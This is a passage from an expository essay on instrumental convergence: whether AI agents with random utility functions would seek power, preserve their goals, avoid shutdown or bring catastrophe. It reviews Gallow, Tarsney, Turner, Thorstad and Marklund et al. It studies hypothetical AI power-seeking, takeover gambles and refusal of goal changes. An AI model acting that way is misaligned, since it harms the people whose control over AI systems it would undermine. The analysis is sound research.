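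This argument is correct, but it depends on letting utility range over everything, including actions. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, considers the case where only the final state has value. Suppose a machine can end up in a red room or a blue room. From one corridor it chooses red, and from another, with the same two rooms available, it chooses blue. If it cares only about where it ends up, both choices can be best only if the rooms have equal utility. A utility function drawn at random from a continuous distribution practically never has such ties, so maximising one practically rules out this behaviour.

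Ronny Fernandez replies differently in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*. He accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but he would count a system as an optimiser only if treating it as one is the more efficient way to predict it. The twitching robot fails this test because we must list its twitches before we can write down its utility function, which then adds nothing to the list. By contrast, the short description "it will try to win" predicts a great deal about a strong chess program.

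Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes systems towards having goals. That is plausible for a machine that already cares somewhat about outcomes, since it has a reason to remove habits that get in the way of the outcomes it prefers. The twitching robot doesn't care about outcomes, so it has no such reason, and the push towards coherence would not make it start caring about them.

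### Ngo's partly random agents

Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, objected to the claim that most utility functions lead to agents that seek survival and resources. He asked us to imagine an agent that takes some of its actions at random. Any simple utility function we propose for it will eventually fail, because the agent will do something that is not optimal under that function. Only an extremely complicated function fits its behaviour exactly, and that function becomes more complicated the longer the agent runs.

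For example, suppose a machine makes a million yes-or-no choices and settles 1% of them by tossing a coin. A utility function that makes exactly those choices uniquely best has to contain the results of about 10,000 tosses, which takes about 10,000 bits. In Arbital's lottery, each extra bit halves a function's weight, so this one has practically no chance of being drawn. But the machine itself needs only a short program and a coin, so a lottery over machines could easily produce it.

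One technical reply is that computers usually generate random numbers from a short program and a starting number, so the 10,000 bits shrink to a few hundred or fewer. Another is to attach a note to each action that came from a coin toss and let the utility function count the notes. Ngo answered that agents can be built in countless ways, so we would need notes for every possible way of choosing an action, and it would then be simpler to study the programs directly.

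The most natural reply is that the machine pursues a simple goal and makes random errors 1% of the time. Ngo expected this reply, and it seems right, but it limits what his example shows about safety. A machine that gathers energy at 99% of its steps and tosses a coin at the rest will probably end up with a lot of energy, which is a problem for its owners even though its exact utility function is enormously complicated. Ngo's argument gives us a reason not to estimate danger by counting utility functions, but little reason to think that partly random agents are harmless.

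### Would simple goals restore the bias?

The twitching robot's utility function is usually very long, whereas "keep the lamp on for as long as possible" is short. This suggests a reply to both Shah and Ngo. If we draw utility functions at random with a strong preference for short programs, as Arbital does, we should seldom get one that describes a meaningless list of movements. We might then get goals about the world again, and agents that tend to try to survive. Turner thought that the functions that favour seeking power might have most of the probability under such a preference.

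But short programs don't have to describe goals about the world. "Issue the command *off* at every step" is short, and so is "die at the first step". Turner pointed out that a fairly simple function can reward any particular action at any particular time. He therefore expected that, for utility functions over actions and observations together, a preference for simplicity would change the numbers but not bring back a general tendency to survive. His two guesses are presumably about different domains, since otherwise they couldn't both be right.

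Shah once sketched a proof that favoring simple utility functions would leave the bias mostly intact. The sketch starts with a utility function that makes dying best and takes $K$ bits to write. In the lamp example, we can swap the warning-light recording with any of the 512 others and get 512 functions that make living best. Each is the original function plus an instruction to make the swap, so it should take only slightly more than $K$ bits. If so, together they should outweigh the original.

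The trouble is that the instruction has to say which of the 512 swaps to make, and this takes 9 bits. It also has to describe enough of the environment to identify the recordings, which takes a further $c$ bits. The total weight that the sketch guarantees is therefore

$$512 \times 2^{-(K+9+c)} = 2^{-K} \times 2^{-c}$$

The factor of 512 cancels out. If describing the environment takes 100 bits, all the functions that favour living are together guaranteed only about $10^{-30}$ of the weight of the one that favours dying. Adding more histories doesn't help, because each doubling of their number adds one bit to the instruction. Shah withdrew the claim when a commenter pointed this out.

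The bias may still exist even though this proof fails. The sketch gives only a minimum, and many functions that favour living have short descriptions that don't mention a swap. But nobody appears to have proved that a simplicity-weighted draw favours survival in general. Any proof would also have to account for the choice of programming language. In a world as small as the lamp room, a language with a one-word instruction for "die" could reverse the result.

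### Which domain fits the worry about AI?

The best case for including actions is that people often care how a machine does its work. A developer might want an assistant that never lies to its user, even when a lie would lead to better results. A utility function over outcomes alone cannot express that rule unless the lie leaves a trace that counts as part of the outcome. Trained systems may also acquire habits of action instead of goals for the future. We should not exclude such systems just because including them changes the theorems' conclusions.

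Observations are what a machine actually receives, and defining utility over them gives the cleanest mathematics. But a machine whose utility depends only on its camera recording might, like the robot with the printed picture, guard a screen in front of its lens and be nearly indifferent to the rest of the world. The ratio of $10^{196}$ to 1 is therefore a poor guide to how much of the world such a machine would rearrange.

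Omohundro and Bostrom describe a worry about machines that predict the future and choose actions to change it. This worry fits utility functions over what happens in the world, including what happens along the way. They did not have in mind an agent whose goals are an unstructured list of its own movements, and nobody would pay for one. People want machines that cure diseases and make money, and they judge these machines largely by whether they succeed.

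Drawing a utility function at random from those about the world seems the right choice, provided we acknowledge that it assumes the machine cares about the world. The draw determines only which outcome the machine prefers. Shah's argument shows that rationality does not force a machine to care about outcomes, so anyone who uses these counts to predict how real systems will behave needs a separate reason to think that the way people build them would make them care.

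## What does general decision theory say about an agent with random desires?

Turner's theorems are about agents that collect rewards as they move through a fixed set of states. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what happens without those restrictions. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who can face any decision. Each decision consists of the acts available to her, their possible results and how likely each result is. Gallow then draws her desires at random and works out which act is best for her.

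Sia's desires are a utility function over *worlds*, which are complete histories that include her own actions. Gallow assumes that the utilities of different worlds are independent and have the same mean. He also assumes that each world's utility is as likely to be a given amount above the mean as the same amount below it.

### Even odds between any two acts

It follows that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts that differ in their expected consequences. The difference between their expected utilities is

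$$\sum_{W} \big[P_A(W) - P_B(W)\big]\,\big(D(W) - \mu\big)$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if Sia performs act $A$, $D(W)$ is the utility of that world, and $\mu$ is the average utility. Now replace each world's utility with its mirror image, as far below the average as it was above. The whole sum changes sign, so Sia's preference reverses. The draw is as likely to produce the mirror image as the original, so each act wins half the time. (Gallow's own proof is more technical.)

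If Sia can either build a bigger computer or leave things as they are, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. If she has more than two acts to choose from, none can have more than a 50% chance of being the best, because the best act has to beat every rival. Gallow also proves that with $n$ acts, each has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

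### Leaving less to chance

Within those limits, some acts are more likely than others. Suppose Sia must send a parcel by train, plane or ship. The train will certainly take it to Milan. The plane is equally likely to take it to Oslo or Cairo, and the ship is equally likely to take it to any of four other ports. Sia's utilities for the seven destinations are drawn independently from the same normal distribution.

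The plane's expected utility is the average of two random numbers, and the ship's is the average of four. Averages bunch together around the middle, so they are seldom very high or very low. How widely an act's expected utility varies is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_{W} P_A(W)^2}$$

which is 1 for the train, about 0.71 for the plane and 0.5 for the ship. The train is best for Sia about 38% of the time, the plane 33% and the ship 29%, the same percentages as in Gallow's own illustration. The train is also the likeliest to be the worst.

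Gallow doesn't think this bias has much to do with Bostrom's list of things that most agents would pursue. An agent that improves its own mind can't be sure what it will decide to do afterwards, so cognitive enhancement probably leaves more to chance. If Sia is disruptive, even staying alive may leave more to chance than dying. The bias also disappears if an agent's choices leave nothing to chance, as when a perfectly informed agent acts in a deterministic world.

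### Keeping desires and keeping options

Gallow's second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between prizes $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make her choose $a$. She can bring about three histories: she keeps her desires and takes $a$, keeps them and takes $b$, or changes them and takes $a$. If the utilities of these histories are independent draws from the same distribution, each history is equally likely to be best, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

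With three prizes, the probability rises to 3/4. The changed Sia would also have three prizes to choose from, but this doesn't help the present Sia, because the changed Sia would choose according to new desires unrelated to her present ones.

The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose that each day Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. On the first day she will probably wait, because her favourite is probably among the later prizes.

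Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices like this. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the outset and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent works out what she will want to do later and takes that as given when she chooses now. Gallow illustrates the difference with someone who has studied Sia's program and can predict her perfectly. If he predicted that she would give him one paperclip tomorrow, he has already given her 100. Today she can give him 90 not to tell her what he predicted.

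Suppose Sia wants paperclips and chooses whichever act would be the best news about how many she will end up with. Once she knows the prediction, she will refuse to give up a paperclip, because doing so can only leave her with one fewer. The predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing. A sophisticated Sia therefore gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and one more tomorrow, which leaves her with 9, while a resolute Sia gives up only the one and ends up with 99.

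Both kinds of agent usually wait for a later prize. The resolute Sia does so because most of her plans begin with waiting, and the sophisticated Sia because she compares the first prize with the best of the others.

An agent can be biased towards further choices without being biased towards survival. Gallow offers Sia a choice between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same offer again. If she can play at most twice and the utilities of the possible histories are independent draws from the same normal distribution, taking the safe option straight away is best only about 36% of the time, so she usually plays at least one round.

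The example works because the safe option leaves Sia with nothing further to decide. A machine that stays out of danger usually has many decisions left to make, and then the same bias favours survival. Gallow argues that we have to know which kind of decision Sia faces to tell which option the bias favours.

### Why Gallow finds the support weak

Bostrom called existential catastrophe the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine. Gallow thinks the three biases he describes don't support that strong a claim on their own. An act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either.

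It is also unclear whether the biases favour extermination. A world without people might be easier to predict, but the outcome of trying to exterminate them would depend on how they fought back. Without people, Sia might face more choices, because nobody could switch her off, or fewer, because other agents would no longer present her with decisions. People may try to change her desires, but they may also help satisfy them.

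Gallow points out that something useful may still not be worth its cost, as with the $20,000 plane ticket. He doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have told him that such things would cost a superintelligence little. He replies that this assumes something about Sia's desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want.

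This reply is fair for an agent that may dislike the effort itself, but it is weaker for one that cares only about results, such as the machine that wants decimals of pi. For that machine, the drawback of building a power station is that it uses energy that could have gone to computing decimals, and better engineering uses less of it.

### The argument with forum readers

Gallow had earlier posted a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on an online forum. One reader objected that none of the decisions in the draft involved anything like gathering resources or improving technology for later use. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which Sia could edit slightly at each of a million steps. Early on, she could also improve her technology to make her later edits larger. The reader expected the vast majority of random utility functions to favour this early improvement.

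Gallow answered that he wasn't confident what would happen in that world. He was confident only that a resolute Sia, who settles on a whole plan at the outset, is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair. Power-seeking plans have an advantage if there are more of them, and a disadvantage if they leave more to chance. He had no idea which effect would be larger.

The reader correctly replied that the question is how the best plan *begins*, which comparing two whole plans doesn't answer. If 99 of 100 equally promising plans begin with better technology, the best one has a 99% chance of beginning that way, even though any two plans are equally likely to be the better one. But the reader then suggested making the world predictable and giving Sia the same number of actions with or without the better technology, so that neither of Gallow's biases would apply. With that change, plans that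 begin with better technology no longer outnumber the others, so the claim that the best plan begins by gaining control needs another argument.

A smaller case shows what that support could be. A robot in the middle of a long track first chooses a slow motor or a fast one. It then has nine turns, and on each it can go left, go right or stay put. The slow motor moves it one metre per turn and the fast one ten. With either motor, there are $3^9 = 19{,}683$ possible sequences of moves. If every history has an independent random utility drawn from the same distribution, each motor is best half the time.

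Now suppose that the robot wants to finish as close as possible to a mark chosen at random from 181 marks, spaced one metre apart, from 90 metres left of the start to 90 metres right. The motors tie if the chosen mark is the start. The slow motor is better for the other 18 marks within nine metres of the start, and the fast motor is better for the remaining 162, or about 90% of the total. Each motor can reach 19 stopping places, but the fast motor's are spread along the whole track, so one of them is usually fairly close to the chosen mark.

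Gallow's independence assumption rules out a utility function like this, because the robot values neighbouring spots almost equally. Several readers objected to the assumption for that reason. Gallow said he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of and asked one critic for a better one. The readers' argument for early control is good if similar futures have similar utilities, as they do for most goals people would describe. But that is a substantial assumption about Sia's desires, and knowing nothing about them doesn't justify it.

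### Tarsney's definitions of power

Tarsney agrees with Gallow that nobody had given a satisfactory general argument that most agents pursue power, and he tries to prove what he can. He compares the positions an agent can put itself in by the *lotteries* (assignments of probabilities to final outcomes) it can bring about from each one. A position gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries.

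Tarsney requires that shuffling utilities among outcomes make no difference, but he doesn't assume independence. The draw must also give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small the region. And it must practically never make all outcomes equally good, since an agent with no preferences has no goals.

He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent with a random utility function must choose between two positions, one more powerful than the other. Convergence is *weak* if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strict* if it is more likely to, and *absolute* if it does so with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions.

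| What makes one position more powerful | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and more | Strict |
| It allows some improvement on each of the other's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| It offers more once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| It allows improvement in every direction once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

Suppose a canteen chooses tomorrow's lunch at random from four dishes, each with a 25% chance. An agent with a vote can raise any one dish to 50%, and the other three share the rest equally. This is power of the second kind. Whatever the agent likes to eat, it does better with the vote unless it likes all four dishes equally.

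Gallow had warned that results like this can be trivial. If power means an ability with no drawbacks, then having it is never bad, but neither is having a free supply of birthday candles. Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they also show when an agent will take risks. Every agent with preferences about lunch would accept some chance of getting its least favourite dish in return for the vote, though that chance might have to be tiny.

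He thinks the results also support several items on the traditional list. A dead agent is left with a single lottery, which a living one could roughly match by doing nothing. An agent with new information can always ignore it. Money and energy may help with almost any goal. He acknowledges that this is somewhat idealized, because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others.

### Power that nobody can rank

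Suppose the canteen offers the agent a choice between the vote and a veto. The veto removes one dish and gives the other three equal chances. Which is more powerful?

An agent that is easy to please might give three dishes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 with the veto and 5/6 with the vote. An agent that is hard to please might give one dish a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the vote. A random agent will therefore probably choose the veto if the draw mostly produces agents that are easy to please, and the vote if it mostly produces agents that are hard to please. Both kinds of draw can satisfy Tarsney's conditions.

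He uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions can show which of two a random agent is likelier to choose. For some pairs, the likelier choice will always depend on how the utility function is drawn. To predict the choice, we would need to know something about how the agent came to have its utility function.

The difficulty matters less if an agent can get *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whether it is easy or hard to please, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about machines with a real chance of such power. It may not be very informative about machines in a world like ours, where nobody comes close to controlling everything and trying to do so usually has significant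 drawbacks.

Even absolute power may not be worth gambling for. Suppose the agent can try to take over the canteen. If it succeeds, it chooses the dish, and if it fails, it gets the dish it likes least. If it doesn't try, each dish has a 25% chance. The agent that is hard to please should try if its chance of success is above 25%, but the agent that is easy to please should try only if its chance is above 75%. Tarsney leaves open how high the chance of success would have to be for a machine seeking power over humanity.

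### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Gallow's and Tarsney's results are compatible because they concern different choices. Gallow gives even odds between any two plans, while Tarsney, who says that agents tend to choose power, compares positions from which an agent can still choose among many plans. Gallow also finds that Sia favours choices that leave her more options. Both deny that this settles whether advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous.

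They differ mainly on whether an agent may care how it gets to an outcome. In Gallow's model, every world includes a record of what Sia did, so two routes never lead to the same world. As a result, no position can offer everything another does and more. Gallow thinks this model is realistic, because an agent that enjoys calculating pi might not want to stop calculating to get rid of humanity.

The canteen vote shows how much depends on this. In Tarsney's framework, the agent practically always accepts the vote if it is free. In Gallow's, having a lunch after voting for soup and having the same lunch without voting are different worlds, each with its own random utility. Sia has four plans that use the vote and one that doesn't. If the utilities come from the same normal distribution, she uses the vote a little over 80% of the time.

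So the tendency remains but is no longer certain. Tarsney suggests something similar about agents with preferences over their own actions. If we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. Absolute convergence would fail, but he thinks the weaker kinds might still hold, and he leaves the question for another paper.

### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

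Gallow calls keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. They claim that an agent who abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

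A critic gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose this desire overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She knows this but doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she still has the goal, and leaves the wall unfinished on the second, when she no longer has it. If Southan and colleagues are right, she was never instrumentally irrational.

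Southan and colleagues anticipate the natural objection that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will lack the means you need later. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time Marian fails to finish the wall, finishing it isn't her goal.

The fullest reply so far seems to be the critic's own, in a forum discussion of the paper. The critic argues that Marian's mistake is failing to take a necessary means to her end, whatever she wants by the time the wall is left unfinished. On the first day she wanted the wall to be blue and knew it wouldn't be unless she pressed the button, but she didn't press it.

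Another participant in the discussion distinguished two things an agent might maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ is the agent's present goal, and $V_t$ is its goal at time $t$. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for 100 days, but is offered a change that will make it want cakes from the second day on. With the first formula, it compares 1,000 paperclips with 10 and refuses. With the second, it has no such reason to refuse, and it would do best by adopting a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

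Southan replied that he claims only that giving up a goal isn't instrumentally irrational. He said the paper doesn't predict what machines will do or assume that they want to be satisfied. He accepted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

An agent that maximises a fixed utility function over histories, as Sia does, uses the first formula or something like it. Its ranking already includes histories in which it changes its goal, and it will refuse the change whenever refusing leads to a history it ranks higher. Southan and colleagues may be right that a rational agent needn't work this way. But if Marian does, and she loses nothing she cares about by pressing the button, she will press it.

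## Would the outcome be a catastrophe for people?

An agent can want power without wanting enough of it to ruin anybody. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
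- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization in a single sentence when he defines instrumental convergence. Thorstad thinks each step needs its own argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone who wants money wants to rule the world.

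The bank example works because Thorstad has scruples. An agent's utility function covers everything it cares about, including any scruples, and a random one would include them only by luck. Thorstad describes two ways an agent's goals could be bad enough to matter. The agent might give far too little weight to people losing control (catastrophic underweighting), or it might value something else so highly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that loss (rapid swamping). A utility function that carries no information about human values will very probably underweight them. Thorstad doubts that developers would produce such an agent, but this section is about what the agent would do if it existed.

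### Ruin without a struggle for power

The agent's goal can be ruinous even if power plays no part in the story. Suppose 300 yes-or-no facts describe the world, and people can survive only while 20 of those facts stay as they are now: the air contains oxygen, rain falls on the crops, and so on. The agent can set every fact as it likes, and each complete state of the world has its own independent random utility. Every state is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the favourite keeps all 20 vital facts with probability

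$$\frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The agent's favourite state differs from the present one in 150 facts on average. The agent changes those facts to reach that state, and people die as a side effect.

The same kind of counting that showed shutdown to be unlikely applies here. If the agent can bring about $N$ outcomes and $G$ of them are acceptable to people, then its favourite outcome is acceptable for a fraction $G/N$ of randomly drawn utility functions. The fraction depends on which outcomes the agent can bring about. A machine that can only move pieces on a chessboard has no harmful outcomes to choose from, whatever its utility function.

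Arbital's lottery gives short programs higher probability and rules out independent utilities, so this count doesn't apply to it directly. Arbital relies instead on the *complexity of value*, a thesis about human values. According to this thesis, the attainable outcome that a random utility function ranks highest will very probably be worth almost nothing, "the moral equivalent of paperclips".

### Is human value complex?

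In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky presents the thesis that an AI's utility function would have to contain a lot of data for the AI to do acceptably good things without further guidance from people. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom and adventure.

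Reducing the list to a single item, such as happiness, may not protect the others, such as freedom. An AI that cares only about happiness might give people more freedom to make them happier if it could influence them only slightly. A powerful AI would have more effective ways to increase happiness, and Yudkowsky expects it to produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

Happiness is not simple either. Yudkowsky imagines programmers asking an AI for "worthwhile happiness". It suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The programmers explain that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmers' answers adds something the AI could not have worked out from the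 earlier ones.

Yudkowsky also argues that no clever principle is likely to shorten the description, because most long strings of data have no short description. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed by even 10 bytes. This is weak evidence about human values, because they weren't chosen at random. Evolution and culture produced them, and might have left more of a pattern than we can see. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can prove the thesis without first settling what makes claims about value true.

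The idealised agent also makes the thesis harder to defend. Yudkowsky mentions a possible computing machine with about 100 internal states that finds human values by re-running evolution until it produces a species rather like ours. He sets this aside because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. An agent with unlimited computation could have a utility function of this kind.

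But a lottery would almost never produce this utility function. Describing a machine with 100 states takes roughly 1,700 bits, so the function has a weight of about $2^{-1700}$ in Arbital's lottery. The case against random utility functions therefore needs a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's thesis. Even if human values could fit on a page of computer code, a lottery would have practically no chance of selecting them.

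The thesis has one more part, the *fragility of value*. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of a good life might produce none of the value instead of 95% of it. For example, it might get everything right except the requirement that somebody be conscious to live the life. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) illustrates this with a machine that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. The machine assigns the same values to the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1, so it crashes the trains. The paper proves that nearly correct utility functions with ruinous results exist under quite general conditions, but it doesn't estimate how often one would arise. The argument about random utility functions doesn't depend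 on fragility, because a random utility function isn't nearly correct.

### Random behaviour and random goals

Even if most possible worlds are worthless to people, an agent that acts at random might never reach one. Marklund and colleagues' robot with random behaviour fell over. They built a formal model to explain why a robot with a random goal is much more dangerous.

In the model, a designer's preferences give each outcome $o$ a *true reward* $r^*(o)$, and the environment gives each outcome a probability $\rho^*(o \mid \pi)$ under each policy $\pi$. A policy or reward function is *uninformed* if it carries no information about the true reward or the true environment. Marklund and colleagues compare two values:

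$$V_0 = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_o \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\, r^*(o)\Big] \qquad\qquad \overline{V} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_o \rho^*(o \mid \pi_{\bar r})\, r^*(o)\Big]$$

$V_0$, the *contemporary value*, is what the designer can expect from the best uninformed policy. $\overline{V}$, the *primordial value*, is what the designer can expect from $\pi_{\bar r}$, the policy of an agent that has perfect knowledge of the environment and maximises $\bar r$, a reward function chosen without any information about what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues take $\bar r$ to be the uninformed reward function that is best for the designer on average, so a typical one does no better on average.

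Suppose a robot has a million possible motor programs. With 990,000 of them, it ends up lying harmlessly on the floor. Each of the other 10,000 rearranges the neighbourhood in a different way that people would hate. If we pick a program at random, the robot ends up on the floor 99% of the time. But if we give each of the 10,001 outcomes an independent random reward and let the robot find the program that produces the best one, it ends up on the floor only once in 10,001 draws on average. The number of programs that lead to an outcome no longer matters, because a perfectly informed robot can find the right program however rare it is.

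The danger in this example comes from the difference between counting policies and counting outcomes. Marklund and colleagues build a similar difference into their simplest case by assuming that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. This is plausible for a robot that can barely stand, but much less so for a machine wired to the controls of a chemical plant, where pressing buttons at random could do a lot of harm. The gap between the two values is therefore an assumption about the environment, which they use to bound how much information a safe reward function needs and to show that a suitably limited agent can do better than $V_0$.

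### A scale for catastrophe

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) later replaced these two values with a pair that does not depend on how well any agent performs. The first step is to choose what to compare an outcome with. An outcome can fall short of the best possible result without being a catastrophe, since a slightly worse cure for cancer is still a cure. The worst possible result isn't the right comparison either, because only a malicious agent would aim for it. Loggers who clear a rainforest cause a disaster for its animals, but a smaller one than people who set out to torture the animals would cause.

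One of the new pair is the baseline value, here measured by the designer's own preferences:

$$V^{\emptyset} = \mathbb{E}\big[r^*_\gamma(H^{\emptyset})\big]$$

$H^{\emptyset}$ is the course of events without the agent, and $r^*_\gamma$ adds up the true reward along it, with later steps counting for less. An agent does harm if it brings the designer less true reward than this total. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm by this standard, so a definition of catastrophe also needs a threshold for how much harm counts.

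The *orthogonal value* provides it:

$$V^{\perp} = \mathbb{E}\big[r^*_\gamma(H^{\perp})\big]$$

$H^{\perp}$ is a course of events that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution, the one the shortest computer program can describe. The present world is not independent of our preferences, because people have long worked to improve it and will continue to. Evolution has also fitted people to the world. For example, we want oxygen and the air contains it, though nobody arranged that. The orthogonal value is roughly what remains without this fit between the world and our preferences.

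Performance $V$ is then *η-catastrophic*, for a degree $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

At $\eta = 1$, the agent has erased the whole gap between the baseline and the orthogonal value, and at $\eta = 0.5$ it has erased half. The definition makes sense only if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, which Marklund and colleagues expect in all but contrived cases. Cross and colleagues use the same term differently. Their $\eta$ is a level of human value that the outcome is at or below, so a smaller $\eta$ is worse.

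$V$ is an average over everything the designer is uncertain about, including which written specification would capture the designer's own preferences, so it doesn't show how much the outcomes vary. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that always brings 50 gets the same degree, 0.5, as an agent with equal chances of bringing 100 or 0. An agent with a 90% chance of bringing 112 and a 10% chance of bringing 0 averages 100.8, so by this definition it does no harm, though most people would want to know about the 10% risk.

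The scale also rates outcomes from the designer's point of view. Thorstad notes that one could deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, for example because our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are. That gives little reassurance here, because nothing about a random utility function makes an agent want such successors.

### The gridworld

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a toy world that occupies one square at a time on a grid of 48 by 48. The edges join up, so moving off the left side leads back to the right. The designer wants the world to be near one square, $S^+$, and away from another, $S^-$:

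$$r^*(s) = g(d_+) - g(d_-), \qquad g(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here $d_+$ and $d_-$ are the numbers of steps from the current square $s$ to $S^+$ and $S^-$, and $\sigma$, set to 5, determines how quickly the reward fades. $S^+$ and $S^-$ are each equally likely to be any square.

Past human effort has typically brought the world within about ten steps of $S^+$. Without an agent, the world has an 80% chance of moving one step closer each turn and otherwise stays where it is. Each turn counts for 90% as much as the one before. The designer would get about 4.1 if the world stayed where it started, and further improvement adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8.

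The orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a path unrelated to the designer's preferences is as likely to pass near the square the designer hates as near the one the designer loves, and the rewards cancel on average. An agent does no harm if its performance is 7.8 or more, and it is 0.5-catastrophic if its performance is 3.9 or less. An agent with a performance of 7 does some damage, but only to a degree of about 0.1.

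### The Minecraft city

Nobody would care what happened to a square on a grid, so Marklund and colleagues turn to *Minecraft*, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Their version has a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. A human player has spent a long time building a city and wants an AI to help finish it. The designer has in mind an ideal city and a worst one, in which every building looks like a giant spider.

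One very simple distribution over Minecraft worlds makes every possible arrangement of blocks equally likely. The essential part of the Python program for it is 12 characters long. Almost none of these arrangements contain a decent building or park, so the city is gone. Another simple program picks a single world made entirely of air, which also has no city.

Marklund and colleagues argue that no program of 12 characters or fewer is likely to do much better, because 12 characters are too few to describe something the designer wants. They are also too few to describe the spider city. The orthogonal value in Minecraft is therefore terrible but well above the worst case, as the researchers wanted.

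The argument is informal, but they also prove a limit on what simple distributions can do. Write programs in bits, and let $C(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces the world $x$ and $C(p)$ the length of the shortest program that describes the distribution $p$. Then

$$p(x) \le 2^{-\left(C(x)\, -\, C(p)\, -\, 2\log_2 C(p)\, -\, c\right)}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the programming language. If a city takes 10,000 bits to describe and the distribution takes 100, the chance of getting that city is at most about $2^{-9887}$, apart from the constant. But a designer would be happy with many different cities. A related theorem covers whole sets of worlds, and its limit is strict only if few programs produce an acceptable world. That is close to what the Minecraft argument set out to show.

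The result also depends on the choice of programming language, since someone could invent one in which the ideal city has the shortest program of all. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such a language as pathological and expect any common language to give the same result as Python. They leave open whether there is some deeper reason why simple worlds are bad for people.

### From simple worlds to random goals

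The definition of orthogonal value doesn't involve an agent with a random goal. Marklund and colleagues first tried to define the lower end of the scale as what a maximally competent agent would achieve with a goal unrelated to human preferences, but they dropped the idea because it relied on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. This leaves a gap in the argument, since we can't conclude from the definition alone that a random utility function leads to the orthogonal value.

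An example from Minecraft suggests how to close this gap. Suppose a perfectly informed player can build any arrangement of blocks, and every arrangement has its own independent random utility. The player's favourite is then equally likely to be any arrangement, which is what the 12-character program describes. Under a lottery that favours short programs, the favourite would more often be something very regular, such as a world of solid stone, which is much like the world of air. In both cases, the final world is unrelated to what the designer wants.

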